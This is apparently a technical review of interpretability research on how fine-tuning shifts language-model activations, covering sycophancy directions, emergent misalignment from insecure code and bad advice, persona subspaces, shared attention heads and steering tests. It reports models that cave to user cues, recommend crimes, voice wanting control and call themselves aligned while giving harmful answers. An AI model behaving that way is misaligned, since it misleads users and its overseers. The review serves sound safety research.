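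The agreement between models' similarity rankings is evidence against every behaviour having a completely separate change. If the behaviour-specific parts of the changes were all orthogonal, the angles between changes would differ mainly by chance, and chance differences in a Llama model should not match those in a Gemma model. However, the lengths of the specific parts could also produce some agreement. When the changes share a common part, a behaviour with a longer specific part has lower cosines with all the others. If the same behaviours had long specific parts in every model, the rankings would agree somewhat even if the behaviours were unrelated.

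The agreement says nothing about how large the common part is. Adding the same vector $c$ to 75 specific parts of equal length, all at right angles to $c$, changes each cosine from $s\cdot s'/\lVert s\rVert^2$ to

$$\frac{\lVert c\rVert^2+s\cdot s'}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lVert s\rVert^2}.$$

A generic change moves all the cosines closer to 1 but keeps their order the same, so a similarity of 0.64 is compatible with a huge generic change or with none. The similarity may also reflect broad categories more than fine distinctions. If languages are near other languages and output formats near other formats in every model, the rankings will agree well even if the order within each category is random. This average therefore can't show whether sycophancy, for example, would fall near warmth or near the formats.

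### Sycophancy among related biases

The closest evidence on sycophancy itself comes from comparing behaviour directions within models before and after post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines seven ways an irrelevant cue can make a model give up a correct answer to a multiple-choice question. In the most obviously sycophantic one, the user says which answer they believe is right. In another, called "Post Hoc", the conversation shows a wrong answer that the model has supposedly already given. Others insert a distracting fact or argument, or give worked examples with wrong labels or a misleading pattern.

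For each bias, Gupta and colleagues took questions that the model answered correctly without the cue, and split them into those where the cue changed the answer to the suggested one and those where it didn't. The direction for that bias is the difference between the two groups' average activations. Both groups contain the cue, so unlike Aamir and Bin Adil's direction for prompts containing a challenge, this one can't simply reflect the cue's text. It could still reflect the difficulty of the question, because a model presumably switches to the suggested answer more often when its confidence is low.

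They extracted these directions from instruction-tuned models of five families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When they built a direction from all but one of the datasets for a bias and tested it on the remaining one, the AUROC averaged 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model, so each bias has a reasonably stable direction. The similarity between directions for different biases varied by model. In Qwen, four biases formed a tight cluster: the suggested answer, the distracting fact, wrongly labelled examples and one misleading pattern. These four did not cluster in every model. The table compares the average cosine within this group to the average for the remaining pairs of biases, and the last column gives the cosine between the user's suggestion and the model's own supposed answer.

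| Model | Within the group of four | Remaining pairs | User's suggestion and supposed earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.07 | −0.25 |

A user's suggestion and a supposed earlier answer have similar effects on a transcript, since in both cases the model sticks to an answer that somebody has already put forward. But the cosine between their directions is slightly negative in Llama, and in four of the five models it is no higher than the average for all pairs. As in Baez and colleagues' comparison of Llama and Gemma, whether two behaviours are represented together seems to depend at least as much on the model as on the behaviours.

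These directions represent behaviours, not the shifts caused by fine-tuning, but the paper also has evidence on what post-training contributes. Apart from Qwen, the base models rarely followed the cues. The Llama base model gave way 11 times, compared with about 5,950 for the instruction-tuned version. Only questions a model answers correctly without the cue are counted, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference if the base model answers fewer of them correctly. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by giving rates for OLMo 2, whose developers released the intermediate stages. Before SFT, the model gave way on 5.3% of the questions it knew, and after SFT it gave way on 57.7%. The directions after SFT had an average cosine of 0.83 with those in the final model, so later training changed them relatively little.

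Ordinary SFT can thus make a model defer to several kinds of cue at once. This is a problem for the ordinary control. If the developer started from a base model, a control trained on everyday answers might itself become more sycophantic, and subtracting it would remove part of what the flattering copy had learned. It is another reason to start from an instruction-tuned model, which has probably gone through most of this change already. (The OLMo result comes from a single line of models, and the released SFT model learned from broad data, not from one narrow set.)

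Whether the model reasons before answering may also matter. All these measurements come from models that had to answer with a single letter. In a pilot where the models reasoned first, Gupta and colleagues found that the direction for a given bias was much weaker and mostly unrelated to the one from single-letter answers. The cosine between two behaviours' directions could therefore depend on whether the developer reads the activations before a one-word reply or a long one.

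Steering suggests that the biases in Llama are more closely related than their cosines of 0.07 would usually imply. Gupta and colleagues subtracted the direction of one bias while another was influencing the model, and counted how often the model returned to the correct answer. In Llama, a bias's own direction restored 29.2% of the answers, the directions of other biases restored 21.9%, and a random direction restored 0.8%. In Qwen, the figures were 18.5%, 13.3% and 4.4%. The other directions thus worked about three quarters as well as a bias's own in both models, although the cosines were much lower in Llama.

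A bias's own direction still worked best on average in both models. In a separate probing test on the same two models, it was also better than a single direction pooled from the other biases at predicting which answers would flip. So the biases are not identical. But a cosine of 0.07 is well above chance here, because the directions cover all layers at once (131,072 numbers in Llama), and random directions of that length would have cosines of around 0.003. A small common component, perhaps for uncertainty about the answer, could account for most of the transfer. It is also possible that the later layers respond in the same way to quite different directions, as they did to the eleven refusal directions of Joad and colleagues.

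## Whether different training data for one behaviour lead to the same change

The cosine between the flattery and refusal shifts is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the shifts from two flattery datasets are. Researchers have compared the shifts from different datasets most thoroughly for emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

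Turner and colleagues later produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports, and most work on shared changes uses their three datasets. However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found the effect consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. A barely misaligned model gives few misaligned answers from which to compute a direction, so failing to find a shared direction in such a model is only weak evidence against one.

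### The case for convergence

The main claim that different training data lead to the same change comes from Soligo and colleagues (2025). They took LoRA fine-tunes of one model on different harmful datasets and computed each one's misalignment direction as a difference between average activations. According to Nadaf, the cosines between these directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Ablating one model's layer-24 direction at every layer reduced its share of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Ablating the same direction in two models trained on other data removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

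Published accounts differ on what these directions were. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes each as a difference of averages within one misaligned model, which makes it a behaviour direction. Nadaf describes each as a contrast between the misaligned model and the model it came from, which is closer to a fine-tuning shift. The choice affects what a cosine of 0.8 means, as the algebra below shows.

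Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to study this question in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. Control models trained on correct answers to the same questions did not become misaligned. The SAE had 2.1 million features and was trained on activations from the original model's middle layer. They ranked the features by how much their average activation on 44 test questions rose after fine-tuning, then steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

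The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", activates on pre-training text that quotes morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less so. The increase in its activation after training separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones. Wang and colleagues ranked features by their average increase over nine misaligned models, which favours features the models share, but they report that a single misaligned model is enough to rank the most important features at the top.

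The rest of the pattern varied with the data. Training on blatantly wrong advice raised features for sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice raised one for understatement. The model trained on insecure code had the most unusual set of active features. It was also more likely to talk about wanting control or violating privacy, and less likely to give wrong answers. These comparisons rest on one seed per dataset. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, likewise found across 8 open models and 13 datasets that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can behave very differently.

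### The same content in another format

Li and colleagues compared the directions again using more varied data. One of their datasets contains only unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and no harmful advice. They also rewrote the medical advice and the tastes as programming tasks in which the assistant writes a function that returns the bad answer. The table gives the cosines between the resulting misalignment directions in Qwen 2.5 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B.

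| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine | Range over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice / financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice / insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice / insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice / unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice / medical advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
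| Qwen | Medical advice / unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The direction from medical advice was closer to the direction from bad taste than to the direction from the same advice rewritten as code. Li and colleagues also rewrote insecure code as advice. On average, the code versions of their datasets were 52.5% less effective at causing misalignment than the advice versions.

The rewriting was not entirely neutral. In one example, the original assistant writes code with a faulty check on web addresses, while the assistant in the advice version recommends the faulty check and dismisses the correct one as fussy. Examples in which the assistant defends its mistake probably give the model more information about the assistant's character than examples in which it just makes the mistake.

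*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a related pattern in behaviour. Misalignment learned on one task in one subject carried over well to the same task in other subjects, but much less well to other tasks. For example, when tested as tutors in other subjects, models trained as bad tutors were more misaligned than models trained to give bad critiques.

Li and colleagues ablated directions in the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. They take this as evidence against a general misalignment direction.

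But the effect of ablation depends on where the activations $x$ normally lie along the ablated direction $r$. If $x\cdot r is usually negative, say −4, ablation adds $4r$, which amounts to steering the medical model towards the misalignment of the insecure-code model. In that case, the increase would suggest that the direction does carry over. If $x\cdot r$ is usually positive, the insecure-code direction points towards something that restrains the medical model. The average value of $x\cdot r$ would show which reading is right. Ablating a random direction would also test whether removing almost any direction has this effect.

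### What a shared direction can show

The results of Soligo and colleagues and Li and colleagues seem to disagree, but both can hold if directions converge within a format and not across formats. Li and colleagues found high cosines when both datasets were in an advice or chat format, and low cosines when one was advice and the other was code. Soligo and colleagues used LoRA, while Li and colleagues used full fine-tuning for the Olmo models trained on medical advice and insecure code, but this difference is unlikely to explain the disagreement because Li and colleagues also found high cosines.

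However, neither result establishes whether training changed the models in the same way. Suppose several fine-tuned models read the same harmful and harmless answers. Let $d_m$ be the difference between the average activations on the two sets in model $m$, let $d_0$ be that difference in the starting model, and write $\Delta_m(x)=h_m(x)-h_0(x)$ for the change that training made. Then

$$d_m=d_0+\Big(\overline{\Delta_m}^{\,\text{harmful}}-\overline{\Delta_m}^{\,\text{harmless}}\Big),$$

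where the bars denote averages over each set. If training adds the same vector to every activation, the bracket is zero and every fine-tuned model has exactly the starting model's direction. Two fine-tunes could move a model in opposite ways and still have misalignment directions with a cosine of 1. Since Gröger and colleagues found that most of the change is constant, the bracket may often be small.

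If the models read their own answers instead, the directions also reflect differences between those answers. A model that tends to talk about control and a model that tends to recommend dangerous treatments would then have different directions, even if training had changed both in the same way. A high cosine can therefore come from the starting model, while differences in the text can produce a low one. Two models can also share a feature like OpenAI's despite a low cosine, if the unshared components of their directions are large compared with the shared one.

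Comparing the shifts avoids the first of these problems, because it doesn't involve $d_0$. Nadaf did this for three published fine-tunes of Qwen 2.5 14B on the datasets of Turner and colleagues. After a common component was removed, the shifts scored 0.90 on an index of sharing, compared with 0.11 for LoRAs with random weights. This is better evidence of convergence than the cosines between directions. But random LoRAs are a weak baseline, because fine-tunes on good medical and financial advice might also move a model in similar ways. The three datasets are also similar in kind, since they all consist of advice.

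Another of Nadaf's experiments suggests that code is different. Training one LoRA on bad financial and sports advice together raised the probability of misaligned answers more than merging two LoRAs trained separately on each. Neither of the two pairs that included code showed this extra increase.

### Shared attention heads

Different components could produce the same shift. Transformers move information between tokens through attention heads, several per layer, and each head adds a vector to the residual stream. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for heads that recur across three fine-tunes of Qwen 2.5 3B, which again used the datasets of Turner and colleagues.

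For each fine-tune, they computed a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. They then ran the starting model with one head's output replaced by the fine-tuned model's, and measured how far this moved the activation at layer 23 towards that direction. They did this for all 368 heads in earlier layers and ranked the heads by the size of the shift. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tunes. With random rankings, the expected number would be about 0.001.

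That baseline is too easy to beat, because all three models were given the same 50 pairs, which the medical model had written. The equation for $d_m$ implies that their directions would probably be similar however they had been trained, and the ranking favours heads that can write to that shared direction. Applying the same ranking to a model fine-tuned on good advice would show whether these heads rank highly only after training on harmful data.

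The next test replaced the outputs of each model's five top heads with the starting model's outputs while the model generated answers. The share of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. When the outputs of random heads from the same layers were replaced instead, the rates were 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%. The top heads therefore contribute to misalignment, though the test covered only nine questions, with 16 answers to each.

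Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the three shared heads have the same function in each model by transferring the heads' outputs from one model to another. They scored each transfer by its effect on the probability of fixed misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. A score of 1 means the donor's heads have the same effect as the recipient's own. The financial and sports models scored between 0.98 and 1.19 as donors. The medical model's heads scored 0.83 in the sports model and 0.59 in the financial one. Scores on single questions ranged from 0.02 to 2.73, so the heads are interchangeable only on average.

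The swap involved no generated answers, and the generation test included heads that the models do not share, so the two tests do not show how much of the misalignment in generated answers comes from the three shared heads. The models could share these heads even if training changed different weights, because changes in earlier layers also affect a head's output.

### Did the starting model already have it?

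Many people explain why different datasets lead to the same change by what the model learned in pre-training. A writer who gives reckless financial advice is also more likely to give reckless medical advice, so a model can predict text better if it represents recklessness in general. On the persona account of Marks and colleagues, training on bad advice of any kind would then lead to the same change, because it selects a reckless character that the model could already represent.

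If the account is right, researchers should be able to find the relevant directions before any harmful training. Adding them to the starting model should cause misalignment, and blocking them during training should prevent it. Nadaf tested all three predictions in Qwen 2.5 14B.

Nadaf had the starting model read each response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. For each of four domains, including code, the four main dimensions of the differences in activations formed a "persona subspace". These subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical and random subspaces would score 0.0008. Subspaces for writing style, constructed in the same way, overlapped more, at 0.80. But only 18% of the core common to the four persona subspaces lay within the core common to the style subspaces,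 so recklessness is not simply a style here.

Adding the subspace to the original model raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4% as the strength increased, while adding a random vector had no effect. So the original model already contains enough to produce broad misalignment.

The evidence from blocking is less clear. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout training on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice itself, with its score on the training task falling from 0.90 to 0. It therefore had nothing to generalise from, so the result doesn't show that generalisation in particular needs the subspace. The random subspace probably also carried much less of the activations, which would make it easier for the model to learn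 without it. Removing the persona subspace after training eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

Evidence from the start of training supports the account only weakly. Nadaf measured how much the first update raises the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Insecure code raised it about 7% more than the same code presented as teaching material, but ordinary chat raised it more than either. After training, models trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on the insecure version. The control result that defined emergent misalignment in GPT-4o therefore did not reproduce in this smaller model.

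Nadaf started from an instruction-tuned model, so the subspace could come from earlier post-training rather than pre-training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in the pre-training of OLMo 3 7B. They extracted the first usable directions after 0.22% of pre-training. These steered the finished chat model, though less strongly than later ones, so post-training did not create them.

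However, the early directions had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the directions at the end of pre-training. In a second model, Apertus 8B, early directions for evil had almost no effect on the chat version. Sycophancy is a more promising case for the three copies, because its direction in OLMo changed less during pre-training than those of the other traits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not fine-tune on harmful data, so their results show which directions a fine-tune could use, but not which it does use.

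The starting model also partly determines which questions get misaligned answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's activations on a question before harmful training can predict how aligned its answer will be afterwards. Li and colleagues found that answers were more harmful when the question was closer to the training data in the starting model's activation space. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

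Li and colleagues' group-level Pearson correlation of −0.72 makes the relation between distance and harmfulness look stronger than it is for single questions. They sorted the questions by distance, averaged the harmfulness scores in groups of up to 20, and reported the best layer. Averaging removes most of the noise in single answers. If every group had 20 questions and the relation were linear, the correlation for single questions would be about −0.22, and distance would explain about 5% of the variation between them. A general direction could therefore also explain much of the variation.

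The starting model therefore contains directions that can make it misaligned, but it is less certain that training on every harmful dataset shifts the model along them, particularly for code. One could test this by fine-tuning on bad advice, insecure code, and harmless data in both formats, then measuring how much of each shift lies within the persona subspace. If the share is high for both harmful datasets and low for both harmless ones, the persona account explains the convergence. If it is high for both harmful and harmless advice, the format is a better explanation.

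### One character or several

If harmful training selects a bad character, the model might describe itself as one. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this by training Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets. They asked each model 350 sensitive questions ten times and counted the questions that received at least one harmful answer. They also asked each model whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI system, based on short descriptions.

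| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports and medical advice | 87% to 93% | 96% to 100% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |

Models in the first row also identified their own harmful answers as typical of themselves, while the other three tended not to. The insecure-code model picked its own answer over an alternative 97% of the time when its answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful.

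Format alone does not explain the split, because the legal dataset also consists of advice. The three datasets in the first row all come from Turner and colleagues, while the other three come from two other papers. How each research group wrote its examples may therefore matter more than the subject. This possibility weakens the whole case for convergence, because much of the evidence comes from the same three datasets.

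The activations separate the models less clearly than the self-descriptions do. The directions for harmful answers had cosines of 0.65 to 0.81 among the three models in the first row, but the medical model's direction also had cosines of 0.70 to 0.72 with those of the legal and security models. The directions for describing oneself as misaligned had cosines as low as 0.13. Within each model, the two kinds of direction were nearly at right angles, which might explain how a model can behave badly and describe itself as good. But the harmful-answer directions come from open-ended answers and the self-description directions from ratings and choices, so the difference in tasks alone could explain why they are unrelated.

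Li and colleagues reject the idea of a general evil persona for another reason. Across four models fine-tuned on insecure code, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75, but it averaged −0.08 when the starting models were prompted to be evil. The results varied widely between models. In Gemma, the correlation was −0.84 with fine-tuning and 0.69 with prompting, while in Olmo the figures were −0.65 and −0.66. A prompt that demands evil in every answer also poorly represents a character that appears more readily in some contexts than in others.

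Both sets of prompts planned for the three copies, general knowledge and arithmetic, consist of chat questions, so two flattery shifts could closely match across those sets and still differ from one learned from code. The developer should add a third set, made up of programming tasks, in which the user states a false belief in a comment and the flattering copy writes code that relies on it. The other copies and the controls need the same tasks. If flattery learned from chat then resembles refusal learned from chat more than it resembles flattery learned from code, the shifts reflect the format more than the behaviour.

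## Testing whether the measured change causes the behaviour

Suppose the flattery shifts resemble each other across seeds and datasets, and their cosine with the refusal shifts is 0.1. The developer then knows that training moved the two copies in different directions, but not whether either movement causes the corresponding behaviour or whether the two behaviours depend on different parts of the model.

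A cosine gives every dimension of the residual stream equal weight, but the later layers don't. In an extreme case, the amount the model flatters might depend only on its activation's component along one direction $g$, and increase with that component. Let $g$, $u$ and $v$ be unit vectors at right angles to each other. The shifts $g+3u$ and $g+3v$ have a cosine of only 0.1, yet they raise flattery equally. The shifts $3u+g$ and $3u-g$ have a cosine of 0.8, but the first raises flattery and the second lowers it. The developer has to intervene to find out which part of a shift affects the behaviour.

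### Adding the shift and removing it

The most direct test is to add the flattery shift to the starting model,

$$h'(x)=h_0(x)+\lambda\,\delta_b,$$

and see whether it starts to flatter. The natural strength is $\lambda=1$, because that is how far training moved the copy on average. If $B$ is the rate of the behaviour, the share of the trained behaviour that steering reproduces is

$$\frac{B_{\text{steered}}-B_{\text{start}}}{B_{\text{copy}}-B_{\text{start}}}.$$

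If the starting model accepts 10% of false claims, the copy 80% and the steered model 59%, steering reproduces 49 of the 70 percentage points of increase, or 70%. The developer should repeat the test with the shift of an ordinary control and with a random vector of the same length. If the control's shift also reproduces half of the flattery, much of the effect is generic.

A developer can easily add too much of the measured shift by adding it at every layer. Suppose training inserted one vector at layer 10 and the residual stream carried it unchanged to layer 30. The measured shift would be the same at all 21 layers, so adding it at each layer would add the same vector 21 times. It is safer to add the shift at one layer at a time, or to add at each layer only what that layer contributed.

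The reverse test removes the shift from the flattering copy. Doing this by ablation also deletes whatever the starting model already had along the shift, which made the ablations of misaligned models hard to interpret. Minder and colleagues replaced the component along the shift with the starting model's value on the same input, which undoes only what training changed.

The two tests can give different results. If adding the shift produces flattery but removing it leaves the copy as flattering as before, the copy probably has another way of producing the same behaviour. If removing the shift reduces flattery but adding it doesn't produce any, the shift may depend on other things that training changed, such as how later layers respond to it.

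The effect of adding a direction can depend heavily on the model that receives it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that adding the refusal direction from the Llama 3.1 8B base model to an SFT version made that version refuse 85% of inputs, more than when the same direction was added to the base model. The direction transferred less well to the official instruct version, which had also gone through preference training. The paper's tentative explanation is that SFT leaves a model more prone to refuse and that preference training reduces this tendency. A shift that has little effect in the starting model could therefore still be important in the fine-tuned model.

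### Patching components

Activation patching can help find where a shift that causes flattery comes from. It replaces one component's output in the fine-tuned copy with the same component's output in the starting model, on the same input, and lets the rest of the copy run as usual. The component can be an attention head or an MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of each layer that processes each token separately. If flattery falls, the component was contributing to it.

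Patching every component separately is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

$$\text{effect}\approx(a_{\text{start}}-a_{\text{copy}})\cdot\nabla_{a}B,$$

where $a$ is the component's output and $B$ is now a smooth score, such as the log-probability of a flattering answer minus that of a candid one. The estimate assumes that the score responds in a straight line, and it can even have the wrong sign, so the developer should patch the highest-ranked components properly afterwards.

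In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method to test whether the parts of a model that change most also matter most. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who compared misalignment directions.) They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2 0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B on sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation, using two datasets per task.

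Edge attribution patching scores the connections between components, called edges. It compares a normal input with a corrupted one inside the fine-tuned model. For sentiment, Li and colleagues masked the telling word, such as "tedious" in a film review. For question answering they masked the answer in the passage, and for translation the whole English sentence. The score of an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

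$$S_{u\to v}=\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla_{a_v}L\cdot\Delta a_v\big]\Big|,$$

where $\Delta a_v$ is the change in $v$'s input when only the contribution from $u$ is corrupted, and $L$ measures how strongly the model prefers the correct output. They kept the 400 edges with the highest scores and treated the components at either end as the important ones.

The important edges were concentrated in a few layers. Changes in attention patterns were spread more evenly and were often largest in layers that did not have the highest edge scores. As measured by CKA, the representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of a change is only weakly related to its causal importance.

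We should expect this because the residual stream carries an early change forward, so activations can differ most in the last layers even if training made the important changes much earlier. The study's patching also finds the components that the fine-tuned model uses for a task, including any that training didn't change. A pre-trained model may already have a head that detects words like "tedious", and fine-tuning may only connect its output to the right label. The study gives good reason not to assume that a behaviour is located in the most changed layer, but its patching compares two inputs rather than two models. To find out where training put flattery, the developer needs to compare the fine-tuned copy with the starting model, as Haseeb and Tahir did for misalignment.

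Two checks on the 400 edges are also hard to reconcile. When Li and colleagues kept only those edges and set all others to zero, the models retained at least 90% of their performance. When they corrupted 400 randomly chosen edges, performance fell by 44% to 67%, compared with 79% to 86% for the top 400. GPT-2 Small has more than 10,000 edges, so a random sample contains few of the top 400. If a model can work without nearly all the other edges, corrupting 400 of them should not cut its performance by half. Corrupting an edge may do more damage than setting it to zero, but then the comparison also reflects that extra damage and not only the importance of the edges.

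A further experiment trained models on one task and tested them on another, using 24 pairs of tasks that differed in kind. Training on one task generally made performance on the other worse. The loss tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more important components, with a correlation of 0.5 in GPT-2 Small, so sharing components did not bring transfer.

The relation is weaker in Llama 3.2 1B, where the 24 published pairs give a Pearson correlation of less than 0.3. Some individual pairs show why:

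| Trained on | Tested on | Overlap | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (sentiment) | KDE4 (translation) | 27% | −83% |
| KDE4 (translation) | Yelp (sentiment) | 26% | −6% |
| SQuAD (questions) | KDE4 (translation) | 31% | −7% |
| SQuAD (questions) | CoQA (questions) | 31% | +198% |

Overlap is nearly the same in both directions, but the loss differs. Training on sentiment was destructive in this model regardless of overlap, perhaps because it teaches the model to reply with a single label. The same overlap can accompany a large gain when the tasks are similar. Two tasks may use the same head but require it to do different things.

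To test whether the shared components cause the loss, Li and colleagues froze them and trained the rest of the model. Performance on the other task was better than after ordinary fine-tuning in all nine cases, by 2% to 84%. But they report no comparison with an equal number of other components frozen, so some of the improvement could come from freezing part of the model at all, which limits how much it can forget.

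These results come from small models and conventional language tasks, so it is uncertain how far they apply to flattery or refusal. But if patching shows that the flattering and refusing copies rely on the same heads, training one behaviour could just as well weaken the other as strengthen it.

### Different directions with the same effect

Low cosines are no safer to interpret than shared components. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, managed to produce several behaviours with directions chosen at random. They steered four models towards 11 behaviours, including step-by-step arithmetic, ornate vocabulary and refusal of toxic requests. Their method keeps a fixed direction $d$ at each layer but lets the strength depend on the activation:

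$$h'=h+(w\cdot h+w_0)\,d.$$

They extracted $d$ from labelled prompts, then learned the strengths $w$ and $w_0$ from ten example replies per behaviour. For comparison, they replaced $d$ with a random direction and relearned the strengths. The table gives average scores over the 11 behaviours; the last row is an average of the published scores for each behaviour.

| Steering | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
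|---|---|---|
| Extracted direction, learned strength | 86.5 | 83.6 |
| Random direction, learned strength | 72.4 | 63.1 |
| Extracted direction, fixed strength | 65.1 | 73.8 |
| Random direction, fixed strength | 32.0 | 24.7 |
| No steering | 31.8 | 19.0 |

Random directions with learned strengths were competitive with extracted ones on six of the 11 behaviours, including refusal of toxic requests, but not on ornate vocabulary or positive sentiment. Random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to the extracted ones.

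A low cosine therefore cannot prove that two copies learned different behaviours, or even that they learned one behaviour in different ways. Suppose two copies have the same $w$ and $w_0$ but write to different random directions. They respond to the same input features and may behave alike, but their shifts at that layer are unrelated.

Low cosines still have some value, because this result depends on the learned strengths. With a fixed strength, a random direction did no better than no steering in Qwen and only slightly better in Llama. Direction matters a great deal when the same vector is added to every input, and Gröger and colleagues found that most of the change from narrow fine-tuning is a constant shift of this kind. A low cosine between two mean shifts is therefore more informative when the constant part accounts for most of both changes. Even then, the developer should also compare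 the shifts at later layers, where they may converge.

Hsu and colleagues also trained rank-1 LoRAs, each of which writes a single direction at a layer, and used those directions as probes. The LoRAs steered well on many tasks, but in Qwen their directions detected the relevant concept with only 71% accuracy on average across layers, compared with 66% for random directions and 96% for extracted ones. A direction that fine-tuning uses to produce a behaviour can evidently be a poor detector of it, which is another reason not to conclude much from a small projection on the sycophancy direction.

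### The cross-effect table

Each test so far covers one behaviour. To compare behaviours, the developer can add each shift to the starting model in turn and score all the behaviours each time. The numbers below are invented changes, in percentage points, from a starting model that accepts 10% of false claims, refuses 2% of ordinary questions and replies formally 15% of the time.

| Shift added (invented data) | Accepts false claims | Refuses ordinary questions | Replies formally |
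|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +50 | 0 | +12 |
| Refusal | −9 | +60 | +14 |
| Style | +2 | +1 | +58 |
| Ordinary control | +1 | 0 | +11 |
| Random vector | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Each shift mostly affects its own behaviour, which suggests that the three behaviours are largely separate. The sycophancy and refusal shifts also make replies more formal, but the control does so by about as much. This effect comes from the part the shifts share with the control, so it is not evidence of a link between sycophancy and formality.

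The 9-point drop in agreement with false claims may come mostly from refusals, since a reply that declines to answer cannot accept a false claim. If the steered model refuses 62% of the prompts with false claims, and its other replies accept them as often as before, the overall rate falls from 10% to 3.8%, a drop of about 6 points. Only the remaining 3 points could then reflect an effect on sycophancy itself.

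The zero in the sycophancy row is weak evidence that flattery doesn't reduce refusal, because a refusal rate of 2% has almost no room to fall. Flattery might still make the model refuse fewer harmful requests. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) gives some reason to expect this, since it reports that a compliant persona gates refusal in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table therefore needs another column for refusal of harmful requests, where the starting rate is high.

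The effects may also be asymmetrical. A flattery shift might weaken refusal, while a refusal shift might affect flattery only by replacing flattering answers with refusals. Cosine similarity cannot capture this difference because it is the same in both directions. A second table, made by removing each shift from each copy, would show whether the flattering copy loses its flattery only when the developer removes the flattery shift.

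Hsu and colleagues provide real data of this type from steering models towards refusing toxic requests and then testing them on the other tasks. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 30% on refusal without steering. The last three columns are changes in percentage points.

| Method | Refusal score | Ornate vocabulary | Positive sentiment | Step-by-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
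| Extracted direction, fixed strength | 90% | +1 | −11 | −8 |
| Same direction, learned strength | 95% | −58 | −22 | 0 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 100% | −65 | −79 | −2 |

The first two methods use the same directions and have almost the same effect on refusal, yet their effects on vocabulary differ by 59 points, so a cosine of 1 between two interventions does not guarantee similar side effects. The fall in ornate writing might mean that refusal and style interact, or only that the model declined some of the writing tasks, though it still did the arithmetic and so wasn't refusing everything. To tell which, the developer would have to read the replies or score style only where the model attempted the task. With 50 test prompts per task, one reply changes a score by 2 points, so the smaller differences mean little.

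### How the training objective changes refusal

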